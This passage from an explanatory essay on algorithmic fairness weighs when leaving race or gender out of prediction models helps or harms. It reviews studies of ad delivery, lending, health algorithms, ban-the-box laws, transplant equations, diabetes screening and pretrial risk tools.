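*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the system from outside. Meta does not let advertisers run housing ads without the system, so the researchers ran 36 pairs of ads for other things, such as golf and a hair product, and labeled one ad in each pair as housing. Half of the pairs measured race. In those 18 pairs, the variance for race was above 10 percent for every unlabeled ad and below 10 percent for every labeled one. Meta does not publish the target mix for an ad, so the researchers estimated it from the average results of the labeled ads, which makes those ads look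 closer to the target than they may have been. The change in who saw the ads does not depend on this estimate. Black users made up 60 to 65 percent of the hair product ad's audience without the system and 43 to 44 percent with it.

Across all pairs, the correction reduced the labeled ads' reach by 9.8 percent and raised the cost per person reached by 12 percent. In four of six comparisons for the hair product ad, both groups saw it less often. Meta had also voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but when Imana and colleagues labeled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, 55 to 60 percent of its viewers were still Black.

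Meta has also kept many of its input restrictions. As of May 2026, its advertiser rules, *Special Ad Categories*, prohibit targeting ads for housing, jobs or financial products by gender or zip code. Advertisers can no longer use any version of lookalike audiences for these ads.

### Loans priced without race or gender

A lending model without access to protected attributes can determine what borrowers pay. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited an online US platform whose software approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. US law bars the platform from using race or gender. Their main dataset covered 79,251 three-year loans from 2019 and included every risk variable the lender had used and each borrower's monthly payments.

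Coots and colleagues used a profit test that the economist Gary Becker proposed. A lender charges riskier borrowers more interest to make up for expected losses. If it judges risk correctly, loans to every group should earn about the same return. If loans to one group earn more, that group is paying too much for the risk it carries. They measured profit by the internal rate of return, which is the annual interest rate at which the payments the lender received would exactly repay the loan.

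Default rates would be a poorer test than returns. Suppose a lender estimates every applicant's risk of default perfectly and accepts everyone whose risk is below 10 percent. If most accepted applicants in one group have a risk of 2 percent and most in another have a risk of 8 percent, the groups' default rates will differ even though the lender held everyone to the same standard. Returns avoid this problem because the interest rate is supposed to reflect the risk.

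The test requires knowing who belongs to which group, and the lender was not allowed to ask. The platform estimated gender from first names and race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname and address. In simplified form,

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) · P(place | race).

Suppose 40 percent of the people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in a certain neighborhood. The surname gives odds of 2 to 3 that a person is Black. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of 8 to 3, or a probability of 73 percent. The calculation assumes that within each race, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

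BISG deliberately infers race from proxies, which a blind model may do by accident. In their main analysis, Coots and colleagues used the probabilities as weights, so the person in the example would count as 0.73 of a Black borrower and 0.27 of a white one. This mixes the groups and tends to make the differences between them look smaller. Coots and colleagues cite research suggesting that such estimates can significantly understate racial disparities. Their findings were similar when they instead assigned each borrower to the most likely group.

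Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3 and 8.8 percent a year, while loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 percent. Loans to women earned 9.1 percent and loans to men 8.3 percent. So, relative to their risk, Black borrowers and men got favorable prices, and women paid too much.

A willingness to accept lower returns from safer borrowers would not explain the differences, because Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest, and the lender had set higher target returns for them. Nor does it seem to be the reason that these groups shop around more and accept only good offers. Coots and colleagues simulated a market in which all approved applicants took the loan they first asked for, and the differences remained.

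They next checked the risk estimates for errors. The lender withheld its own risk score, so they trained a blind model on the same variables as a substitute. It was well calibrated for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers but clearly underestimated how often Black borrowers would default. It was well calibrated for men but slightly overestimated women's risk of default. They then trained an aware model, which also received the estimated race and gender, and simulated what would happen if the lender used it.

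| Group | Annual return on actual loans | Blind model's estimate of risk | Change in approval rate with aware model | Change in interest rate with aware model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% | Too low | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic, Asian | 8.3–8.8% | About right | +1 point | Little change |
| Men | 8.3% | About right | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | 9.1% | Slightly too high | +1.5 points | Little change |

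A blind model averages over groups, so the direction of its error depends on the group. It overestimates the risk of default for women if they default less often than men with the same financial record, and underestimates it for Black borrowers if they default more often than others with the same record. Coots and colleagues do not know why such differences remain after accounting for income and credit history, but they suggest that some groups may have less access to informal help from family and friends when money is short.

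The blind model had an AUC of 0.665 and the aware model 0.667, so comparing only their overall accuracy would not have revealed this. Race and gender did almost nothing to improve the ranking of borrowers, but they affected whether a given score meant the same thing for each group.

The missing risk score is the main gap in the evidence, because the substitute model could have errors that the lender's did not. Coots and colleagues checked for this by comparing borrowers who paid the same interest rate, which should reflect the lender's estimate of their risk. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men, so the lender's model probably had similar errors.

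The aware model received BISG estimates of people's race, not their actual race, so some of its improvement could have come from information about neighborhoods. The results also come from one lender, and borrowers were repaying these loans during the pandemic, when defaults may have been unusual. The profit test examines only the price of loans that the platform made, so it would not detect a lender that turned away creditworthy Black applicants at random and priced the remaining loans correctly.

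### A health algorithm with the wrong label

In lending, the label reasonably recorded what the lender wanted to know, but the best-known study of a blind algorithm in medicine found a problem with the label itself. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined commercial software that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra help, such as more nursing attention and appointments. The software scored patients from their insurance claims and did not use race. The researchers had the scores that a large hospital had used for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients, so they did not need to reconstruct the model.

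Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for the program, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The software had learned to predict how much a patient's care would cost, which the designers treated as a measure of need. Its predictions were accurate, and Black and white patients with the same score had about the same costs. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Likely reasons include worse access to care and less trust in doctors. Because patients who need care but don't get it have lower costs, the software rated them as healthier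 than they were.

Adding race to the inputs would not have fixed this, because any improvement in predicting cost would have come partly from predicting lower spending on Black patients. The researchers instead kept race out and changed the label. They trained new models on the same kind of data, one to predict cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group under the cost model and 26.7 percent under the chronic conditions model.

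The comparison separates the effect of the label from that of the inputs, because only the label changed. It does not measure the effect of leaving out race, since the researchers did not compare the software with a version that used race. A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect label because it includes only diagnosed conditions. Patients who seldom see a doctor may still appear healthier than they are.

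### Employers who could not see criminal records

Rules also withhold information from human decision-makers. Many US states and cities have adopted "ban the box" laws, which remove the box asking about criminal convictions from job applications but usually let employers ask later in the hiring process. Supporters hoped that the laws would help Black men in particular, who are more likely than white men to have a record. But when the law withholds the record, race becomes a proxy for it, even though race is a protected attribute that employers may not legally use.

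Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws there barred employers from asking about criminal records on application forms. They randomly varied whether an applicant had a conviction and whether his name suggested that he was Black or white. Where employers asked about records, applicants without a conviction got 63 percent more callbacks than those with one. But removing the question widened the racial gap. At companies that had asked it, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the law and 43 percent more afterward.

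Agan and Starr think employers were guessing who had a criminal record and exaggerating the real difference in conviction rates between Black and white men. A model trained on accurate data would also use race as a proxy if it could, but it would learn the actual size of the difference. People can therefore respond worse than a model to missing information, so the size of this effect may not apply directly to AI systems.

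Because Agan and Starr assigned names and records at random, differences between the applicants cannot explain the racial gap. The estimate of the law's effect is less certain because it rests on a comparison over time between companies that removed the box and companies that had never used it. The experiment measured only callbacks. It cannot show who would have been hired or whether the laws changed who applied.

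*The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (Doleac and Hansen, 2020) used observational data from a large national survey to compare changes in employment as places adopted ban-the-box laws at different times. It found that the laws reduced the chance that a young Black man without a college degree had a job by 3.4 percentage points.

That result has not held up as well. *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2024) corrected errors in the dates and coverage of the laws. The estimate from the original survey stayed about the same, but the much larger American Community Survey showed no significant effect on employment. *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment* (Craigie, 2020) found that the laws made people with convictions more likely to hold government jobs and found no sign of added discrimination against young minority men.

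The laws may also withhold less information than they appear to. Rose (2021), in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?*, used administrative records to study a 2013 Seattle law and found almost no effect on the employment or earnings of people with convictions. One explanation he offers is that employers ran the background check later. In that case, applicants with a record would get more first interviews but few additional jobs, and a study of callbacks would not show that hiring had barely changed.

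## When does leaving out a protected attribute help, and when does it harm?

Ban-the-box laws may have hurt some of the people that supporters hoped to help, and women paid too much at an online lender whose model could not use gender. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in a paper also titled *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that hiding protected attributes from algorithms generally risks this kind of harm. They think people who want fairer results should give a model every useful input, including race, and change how they use its predictions.

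### Keep the data, change the threshold

The same four researchers set out the argument formally in a later paper, *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020). Consider a college with a limited number of places. Let f(x, g) be the expected success of an applicant from group g with features x, and let w_g be the weight that the college gives to success in that group. A college that cares only about grades gives both groups a weight of 1, while one that also cares about equity gives the disadvantaged group more. Either college does best by admitting the applicants with the highest w_g · f(x, g), which means admitting everyone for whom

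f(x, g) > c / w_g,

where c depends on the number of places. If c is 0.5 and the disadvantaged group has a weight of 1.25, its cutoff is 0.4 and the other group's is 0.5. The preference for equity affects only the cutoff. Both colleges want the same f, the most accurate one they can get, and hiding the group from the model can only discard information.

Leaving out a protected attribute can harm the disadvantaged group most, because the same feature may mean different things in different groups. Suppose a firm's managers rate salesmen honestly but give every saleswoman the lowest rating. A model without access to gender learns that ratings predict sales, applies this pattern to everyone and underestimates the women. A model with access to gender can learn that the ratings are informative only for men.

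Kleinberg and colleagues tested the argument on a national survey that followed US students from 1988 to 2000. For 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college, they used high school records to predict who would have a college grade average below 2.75. One model left out race, one included it, and a third used features adjusted so that Black and white students had the same averages. The researchers then simulated a college that admits half of the students. For each model, they ranked Black and white students separately and varied how many they admitted from each group.

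When 14 percent of the admitted class had low grades, Black students made up 7 percent of the class under the blind model, 11 percent under the adjusted one and 19 percent under the aware one. Since all three models used separate lists, the difference came from how well each model ranked students within a list. The blind model put some Black students in the second-riskiest tenth whom the aware model put in the safest tenth. With only 469 Black students, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 7 and 19 percent is large.

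### What the argument assumes

Even with the blind model, the college in this test had to know each applicant's race to draw up two lists. In June 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. An essay in Inside Higher Ed cites the Kleinberg test as a reason to regret the ruling, since colleges that ignore race will misjudge some applicants. But the ruling also bars the separate cutoffs that this argument depends on. With a single cutoff, a model that uses the protected attribute can be worse for the disadvantaged group than a blind one, as in the example of the two postcodes.

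The argument also holds only if people can trust the label or at least correct it. Rambachan and colleagues show that a biased label does not by itself justify leaving out the protected attribute. An employer who knows that performance reviews understate women's productivity can predict the reviews as accurately as possible and then adjust the predictions. This works only if the employer knows roughly how large the bias is. An employer who ranks applicants by the unadjusted predictions will mark women down as the reviewers did. A model that isn't given applicants' sex can mark women down in this way only if it has good proxies for sex, as in the experiments of Ceccon and colleagues.

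Rambachan and colleagues also assume that everyone agrees on what the model should predict. They cite the hospital software that predicted cost as a case where this assumption fails.

Their paper also considers private firms, some of which want to discriminate. When people make the decisions, each characteristic that a regulator lets firms consider improves their predictions but also gives biased firms another pretext for discriminating. If firms use algorithms and disclose the data, the training procedure and the decision rule, the regulator can detect pretexts and should permit any characteristic that predicts the outcome. But this result assumes that the groups have the same average outcome once the other characteristics are known. Group membership would then add nothing to the prediction, so the result supports allowing proxies more than it supports allowing protected attributes.

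### Many models with similar accuracy

Different models trained on the same data can be about equally accurate and still treat individuals or groups very differently, which is called model multiplicity. There may therefore be no single most accurate model, and Höltgen and Oliver (2025) defend blindness to protected attributes on this ground in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*.

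Some predictions are nearly coin flips, so a model can reverse them with little loss of accuracy. If a person has a 52 percent chance of repaying a loan, predicting repayment is right 52 percent of the time and predicting default 48 percent. Reversing the prediction lowers accuracy by 4 points for that person. If a quarter of applicants are like this, a model can reverse the prediction for all of them and lose 1 point overall. In general, reversing the predictions for a share d of people whose chances are a distance m from 50 percent lowers accuracy by 2md. Höltgen and Oliver prove that, for a given loss of accuracy, a model disagrees most with the best model when it reverses the predictions closest to 50 percent first. If most of the people whose predictions are reversed belong to one group, the gap in outcomes between the groups can change a great deal.

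They find that logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes/no outcomes, is especially likely to widen the gap. The method adds up a person's weighted features and converts the total into a probability along an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50 percent. If group membership is a feature, the model adds the same amount to the total of every member of a group. An amount that raises one person's probability from 90 to 95 percent raises another's from 50 to 68 percent. An adjustment that fits the average difference between groups can therefore be much too large at the threshold.

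Höltgen and Oliver used census data from New York to predict who earned at least $50,000. A model given only education and sex predicted a high income for men with an associate's degree, but for women only if they had a master's. It was right 70.0 percent of the time. A model given only education used the same cutoff for men and women, and was right 69.9 percent of the time.

Their main experiments compared aware and blind models on three datasets. Two came from the US census, with sex or race as the protected attribute. One covered the incomes of about 1.7 million people and the other the employment of 3.2 million. The third dataset covered about 69,000 Swiss job seekers, with gender or citizenship as the protected attribute. The researchers used both logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, a more flexible method that combines many small decision trees.

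Leaving out the protected attribute never lowered accuracy by as much as 1 percent, and sometimes raised it. It narrowed the gap between the groups' rates of favorable predictions by roughly 15 to 80 percent. For race in the census data, the gap shrank by about 20 percent. The largest reductions were for sex, with logistic regression on income and boosted trees on employment. These percentages are relative to the original gap, so a small change can look large. In the employment data, for example, the actual rates for men and women differed by only 6 percentage points.

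Multiplicity can also make decisions arbitrary. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) compared how models trained on different random samples of the same data ranked the same applicants. Under any one policy, at most 9 percent of applicants consistently ranked in the top fifth. Removing race made the outcome more arbitrary for most applicants. A model that omits a protected attribute may therefore have a smaller gap between groups but leave individual outcomes more to chance.

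### The Austrian job-seeker algorithm

Höltgen and Oliver apply their argument to an algorithm designed for Austria's public employment service. It sorts job seekers by their risk of long-term unemployment, and the service offers expensive job training only to those at medium risk. The published model, a logistic regression, lowered women's scores and lowered them further for women with care obligations, but did not penalize men for such obligations. It put 5 percent of women and 3 percent of men in the high-risk group, which gets no training. Defenders said it reflected people's real chances on the labor market. Legal and political disputes had kept it out of use when Höltgen and Oliver wrote.

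The study did not have the Austrian data, so it used the Swiss data to build an approximation of the Austrian model. As in Austria, the model predicted whether a person would be employed for at least 6 of the next 24 months, and it excluded people whose predicted chance was below 25 percent.

| Model | Men excluded | Women excluded | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, aware | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.680 |
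| Logistic regression, blind | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees, aware | 3.9% | 8.3% | 0.700 |
| Boosted trees, blind | 4.5% | 6.1% | 0.697 |

With boosted trees, leaving out the protected attribute cut the gap between women and men from 4.4 points to 1.6 and barely lowered AUC. The gap changed much less with logistic regression, the method Austria published.

This shows that the Austrian service did not have to use gender to rank people well, but not that leaving it out does no harm. The blind and aware lending models also had nearly identical AUCs, yet the blind one misjudged the risk of whole groups. AUC also doesn't measure whether training reaches the people it would help. The Austrian design assumes that people at medium risk benefit most. If that is wrong, a fairer split between the groups may still send training to the wrong people.

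Höltgen and Oliver did not compare leaving out a protected attribute with other remedies, such as adjusting thresholds. They recommend testing models both with and without the attribute, and they warn developers not to treat their results as a reason to exclude protected attributes by default, especially in health care.

### Calibrated scores or equal outcomes

Much of this disagreement comes from measuring different things. Critics of blindness usually look at calibration within groups, while Höltgen and Oliver ask whether the groups get favorable decisions at similar rates. Blindness can improve one of these measures and worsen the other.

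Suppose a bank has equal numbers of applicants from groups A and B. Half of each group has a training certificate, so the certificate reveals nothing about a person's group. The bank approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 50 percent.

| Applicants | Actual repayment rate and aware score | Aware decision | Blind score | Blind decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, certificate | 80% | Approve | 70% | Approve |
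| A, no certificate | 52% | Approve | 42% | Reject |
| B, certificate | 60% | Approve | 70% | Approve |
| B, no certificate | 32% | Reject | 42% | Reject |

The aware model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it approves all of A and half of B. The blind model approves half of each, which removes the 50-point gap and lowers the share of correct decisions from 65 to 64 percent. But every blind score is wrong by 10 points, too low for A and too high for B. If the bank also uses the score to set interest rates, members of A pay more than their risk justifies.

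At this threshold, group B gains nothing from the equal approval rates, because the only people whose decisions change are members of A who lose their loans. If the bank instead required a 65 percent chance of repayment, the aware model would reject everyone in B, while the blind model would approve B's certificate holders.

Hiding gender made women look riskier to the online lender than they were. In the census data, however, it raised women's predicted incomes, because women there earned less than men with the same education. Each side can therefore cite real cases where its policy helps the disadvantaged group.

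A calibrated model also reproduces unfairness in the label it predicts. If employers underpay women, a model that accurately predicts women's pay will predict those unfairly low wages. A lender deciding whether a woman can afford a loan may need the accurate figure, but someone judging her ability should not rely on it.

### Race in kidney and lung equations

Medicine is the hardest case because an inaccurate estimate can harm the patient. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* reports that older equations raised Black patients' estimates by about 16 to 18 percent. This made their kidney disease look less severe and delayed treatment. Suppose patients can join a transplant waiting list once their estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise be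 18 would get about 21 and have to wait.

In 2021 two US professional societies recommended an equation for estimating kidney function that uses creatinine, age and sex but not race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, required race-neutral estimates from July 2022. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race inclusive eGFR calculations* explains a further policy that lets Black candidates recover the waiting time they would have had under a race-neutral equation. Hospitals therefore need to know which candidates are Black to repair the damage done by the old equation, even though the new one doesn't use race.

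The repair seems to have worked, at least in part. HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants* summarizes a March 2026 study of 181,314 transplant candidates by Khazanchi and colleagues. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates regained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time. The researchers linked the policy to an increase in transplants among Black candidates. Because donated kidneys are scarce, some other candidates presumably waited longer as a result.

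However, many eligible patients regained no waiting time. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant center. Only 109 regained time, and 104 lacked the old laboratory records they needed as proof.

In October 2024, OPTN removed race from a second formula, the Kidney Donor Profile Index, which predicts how long a donated kidney will last. The index had rated kidneys from Black donors as worse. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) compared the years before and after the change, which also removed hepatitis C from the formula. The share of Black donors' kidneys that surgeons transplanted rose from 66.9 to 71.5 percent, while the share for other donors rose from 70.1 to 72.1 percent.

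Within each of the index's four quality bands, though, surgeons used a smaller share of Black donors' kidneys than before. He and colleagues suggest that surgeons may still be rating these kidneys lower. That is possible, but the rescoring alone could produce the same pattern. A kidney that moves up a band may be worse than those already there and better than those it leaves behind, which lowers the average quality in both bands. Kidneys from other donors tended to move down, and their use rose in every band. Other rules changed during the same period, so even the overall increase may not be due to the new formula.

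Removing race from the equations used to interpret lung tests can both help and harm the same person. Older equations used a smaller normal lung size for Black patients, so a given test result counted as healthier in a Black patient than in a white one. With race-neutral equations, the Black patient's lungs count as more impaired than before. The patient may then qualify for treatment or disability payments, but may also fail a fitness test for a job such as firefighting, or seem too ill for lung surgery.

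### When a worse estimate changes few decisions

An inaccurate estimate does harm only if somebody acts on it. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) measured how often that happens, using survey and laboratory data on about 18,000 US adults. A model that used only age and body mass index was badly calibrated. About 2 percent of Asian patients with a predicted risk of 1 percent had diabetes, compared with just under 1.5 percent of white patients with a predicted risk of 2 percent. Adding ten other facts, including income and family history, did not fix this, but adding race and ethnicity largely did.

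Doctors generally recommend screening people whose risk is above about 1.5 percent. At that threshold, the blind and aware models led to the same recommendation for 84 percent of Asian patients, 93 percent of white patients, 96 percent of Hispanic patients and 97 percent of Black patients.

The remaining patients lost little, because they were close to the point where screening is barely worthwhile. The researchers assumed that detecting a case of diabetes is worth 70 times the cost of a screening. For a patient with risk p, the net value of screening, in units of that cost, is

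70p − 1.

The expected net benefit of screening is zero when a patient's risk is 1/70, or about 1.4 percent. If screening costs $100, a patient with a 2 percent risk who misses it loses $40 in expected value, while one with a 10 percent risk loses $600. Most of the mistakes made by the model that left out race and ethnicity involved patients close to the 1.4 percent threshold, where the loss is small. Including race and ethnicity was worth about $1.50 per person on average, almost $8 for Asian patients and nearly nothing for Black and Hispanic patients.

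The same data can sound much more alarming when we count the mistakes. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, report that the blind model would fail to screen nearly 14 percent of Asian patients who should expect to benefit, and would needlessly screen about 9 percent of white patients. These figures are correct, and so is the earlier description, which weighs how much the mistakes matter.

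Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also show why equal screening rates are a poor goal here. With accurate scores, 93 percent of Asian patients and 76 percent of white patients are above the screening threshold. Equalizing the rates would mean turning away Asian patients with risks of up to about 2.5 percent while screening white patients with risks of only 1 percent.

Other studies also find that leaving out race or ethnicity does little harm in screening. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) tested diabetes models on 477,558 patients. Leaving out ethnicity made the model underestimate risk in Asian and Black patients, but it reduced the benefit to Asian patients by only about 0.3 percent. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) examined heart disease, breast cancer and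 lung cancer. At least 95 percent of people would get the same decision with or without race in the risk scores. Including race increased the benefit by 0.5 to 4.5 percent.

These figures apply when everyone who would benefit can get the treatment. If a health system could afford cholesterol-lowering statins for only the quarter of people at highest risk of heart disease, using race would raise the benefit to Black patients by about 15 percent. The cutoff would then be far above the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile, so a patient whom the model ranked too low would miss a valuable treatment. The 2025 study treated the race-aware models as accurate and averaged their scores to create its blind ones. A blind model built from scratch, with better information about people's health and circumstances, might do better.

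If using race brings only a small clinical gain, other considerations can reasonably decide whether to use it. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor describes having to ask or guess whether patients were "Black, White, or other" before a computer could estimate their risk of heart disease. Patients who dislike the question may trust their doctors less, and some people object to using race whatever the results. But leaving race out for these reasons does more harm when a hospital is rationing care.

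### Conditions for blindness and for awareness

A developer who has the protected attribute can train both versions and compare their scores and decisions in each group. Blindness is more likely to be the better choice when:

- The label probably understates one group's merit or need, and nobody knows by how much. The other inputs must also be weak proxies, or the model will learn the error anyway.
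- Everyone must face the same threshold, and the disadvantaged group has worse recorded outcomes than other people with the same features.
- The two models disagree only about people for whom either decision is nearly as good, so that trust or principle can settle the choice.
- Nobody outside the organization can inspect how it uses the attribute, and it may want to discriminate.

Awareness is more likely to be better when:

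- The label records what people actually care about, and the same features predict it differently in different groups.
- The disadvantaged group does better than other people with the same features, as women did at the online lender.
- The score itself sets a price or guides treatment, so an error affects people far from any cutoff.
- A scarce resource goes to those with the highest scores.
- The decision-maker may lawfully set different thresholds for different groups, or needs to repair the effects of an earlier rule that used the attribute.

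## Can the proxies be removed as well?

A developer who leaves out a protected attribute can also leave out the data that correlate with it. The US Parole Commission partly did this with its Salient Factor Score, which predicts whether a released prisoner will commit another crime. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) reports that the Commission dropped employment, education and family characteristics from the score because they were "heavily correlated with race." It kept prior convictions, which also correlate with race. All eight criminal justice tools that Yang and Dobbie reviewed leave out race and use records of past crime.

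### Dropping correlated inputs

Applied strictly, the rule would leave almost nothing to predict with. Yang and Dobbie checked 11 facts about defendants in New York City, such as their age, past convictions and current charge. Every one had a statistically significant correlation with race. But the dataset had 264,379 cases, and at that size even a trivial correlation is statistically significant. A workable rule needs a cutoff, and might drop only the ten inputs that correlate most with race.

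In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the legal scholar Talia Gillis tested this rule and two others on a simulated mortgage lender. She used about 3,000 mortgage applications from 1990, for which the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had collected extra details about applicants' finances, jobs and properties. The records have more than 40 variables, including race, but do not show who later defaulted, so Gillis had to simulate the defaults. She fitted a model that predicted lenders' approvals without using race, then rescaled it so that the default rate among approved applicants matched a published figure. She used the resulting probabilities of default to generate the simulated defaults. She then trained a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, on 2,000 applicants and used it to predict the default risk of 2,000 others.

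Leaving out a protected attribute did little to hide it. From the other variables, Gillis could predict whether an applicant was older than the area's median age with an AUC of 0.84, and whether the applicant was married with an AUC of 0.90. When she removed race and the ten variables most correlated with it, the gap between the median predicted risks of white and minority applicants narrowed but did not close. Part of the narrowing occurred because a model with fewer variables gives everyone more similar predictions.

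Intuition was a poor guide to which variables to remove. The mortgage variables together predicted whether an applicant was Black better than census postal areas did (AUCs of 0.86 and 0.79), even though zip codes are the standard example of a proxy for race. (The article swaps these figures, apparently by mistake, since it also describes the mortgage variables as more accurate at nearly every cutoff.) The mortgage data include some facts about neighborhoods, so the test did not compare location with finances alone.

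The third rule allows a model to use only inputs approved in advance. Gillis gave a model a short list of traditional inputs, including income, debt relative to income and loan characteristics. Its predictions bunched around the average and were less accurate than those of a model that used every available input except race. She also worries that approved lists would shut people out of credit. In 2010 about 11 percent of US adults had no credit record, and another 8 percent had a record that a common scoring model could not score. A lender may be able to judge these people only from less traditional data, such as rent payments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that one algorithmic lender's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model, with average interest rates 16 percent lower.

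The simulated defaults limit what this exercise can establish. Gillis acknowledges that it reveals nothing about real defaults, but her simulated defaults are also past rejections on a different scale. If loan officers in 1990 turned down Black applicants who would have repaid, the simulation treats similar applicants as likely to default. And because she left race out of the model that generated the defaults, race doesn't help predict default in the simulated data once the other variables are known. The gap that remained after she removed ten variables could therefore come from differences in income or debt, without the model recovering race. Her results on predicting age and marital status don't have this weakness, since they don't involve defaults.

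### Giving everyone the same value

A statistical alternative keeps the correlated inputs and removes only the part of their influence that comes from their correlation with the protected attribute. Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed it in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011), and Yang and Dobbie apply it to criminal justice. The developer trains the model with the attribute included, then enters the same value for everyone, usually the population average, when making predictions.

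A linear model shows why this works. A blind model gives the feature x a weight of b + gd, where gd is the omitted-variable bias, or proxy effect, of the attribute a. A model trained with a included gives x only its own weight, b, and gives a the weight g. The prediction is then

ŷ = bx + gā,

where ā is the average of a. The last term is the same for everyone, so it cannot change how people rank. If the groups' average values of x differ by D, the gap between their average predictions is (b + gd)D in the blind model and only bD in this one.

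For the bank with two postcodes, b was zero, so the method would give every applicant the same score, 0.55. This would remove the gap between the groups, but the bank could no longer tell applicants apart.

A feature usually has some effect of its own. Yang and Dobbie give an example with 100 defendants, half Black and half white. Eighty percent of the Black defendants and 30 percent of the white defendants have a criminal record, and both race and a record help predict who will miss a court date.

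| Model | Predicted risk without a record | Predicted risk with a record | Average for white defendants | Average for Black defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 4% if white, 37% if Black | 58% if white, 91% if Black | 20% | 80% |
| Blind | 11% | 82% | 32% | 67% |
| Same value for everyone | 20% | 74% | 37% | 64% |

The blind model adds 71 points of risk for a record, and 17 of those points are the proxy effect of race. Removing those 17 points narrows the gap between the group averages from 35 points to 27. The 27-point gap remains because more of the Black defendants have a record, and a record predicts missed court dates within each race. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, this method does not remove that source of the gap.

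The adjusted scores are also deliberately inaccurate. In the example, 82 percent of people with a record miss court. The blind model predicts that rate, while the adjusted model predicts 74 percent. The error may not matter to a judge who only wants to rank defendants, but it would matter to a lender setting interest rates.

Yang and Dobbie's second method is to train the model on data from white people alone and apply it to everyone. Race does not vary in the training data, so no feature can pick up its effect. However, somebody has to choose which group sets the standard, and Yang and Dobbie suggest the one whose records discrimination has distorted least.

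### Results from New York

Yang and Dobbie tested both methods on cases of Black and white men whom New York City courts had released before trial between 2008 and 2013. Black men made up 76 percent of the sample. The models predicted which defendants would miss a court date, and 15 percent of them did. The researchers then simulated releasing the half of the defendants with the lowest predicted risk.

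| Model | Black share of those released | Share of those released who missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Blind | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Same value for everyone | 70.4% | 8.40% |
| Trained on white men only | 70.3% | 8.42% |

Most of the increase in the Black share of those released came from leaving out race, which raised it by 5.9 points. Giving everyone the same value for race added another 0.9. With a release rate of 70 percent, this second step added 0.4 points, and with a rate of 90 percent it added almost nothing. The proxy effects were small in these data, although Yang and Dobbie describe them as substantial in ordinary risk tools. Leaving out race barely changed the weights on most inputs. One of the larger changes was for a drunk-driving charge, which lowered the predicted risk by 6.4 points in the model that included race and 7.2 points in the model that left it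 out.

The loss in accuracy was even smaller. Yang and Dobbie calculate that, compared with the blind model, the same-value method would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants over the period and led to 76 more missed appearances. They seem to have applied the percentage differences to all 379,048 cases with a bail hearing, not just to the half that would end in release, so both totals may be twice as large as they should be. The models learned only from men whom judges had released, so they may be less accurate for the others.

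### When the model drops the attribute

The same-value method depends on a good estimate of g, the attribute's own contribution. In *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, Gillis (2024) tested whether a machine-learning model provides one, using the mortgage data and a set of German credit records. She used lasso regression, which can drop features. The fitted models differed in whether they kept the protected attribute and how much weight they gave it. As a result, when she entered the same value for everyone, the predictions and the gaps between groups differed meaningfully from model to model.

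If lasso drops the attribute, the second step has no effect, and the result is an ordinary blind model with all its proxy effects. Lasso is most likely to drop the attribute when the proxies are strong. If the other features almost determine a person's group, a model that gives x a weight of b and the attribute a weight of g predicts hardly any better than one that gives x a weight of b + gd and ignores the attribute. A slightly different training sample can then change which model lasso selects. The method is therefore least reliable on datasets with strong proxies, where it is most needed.

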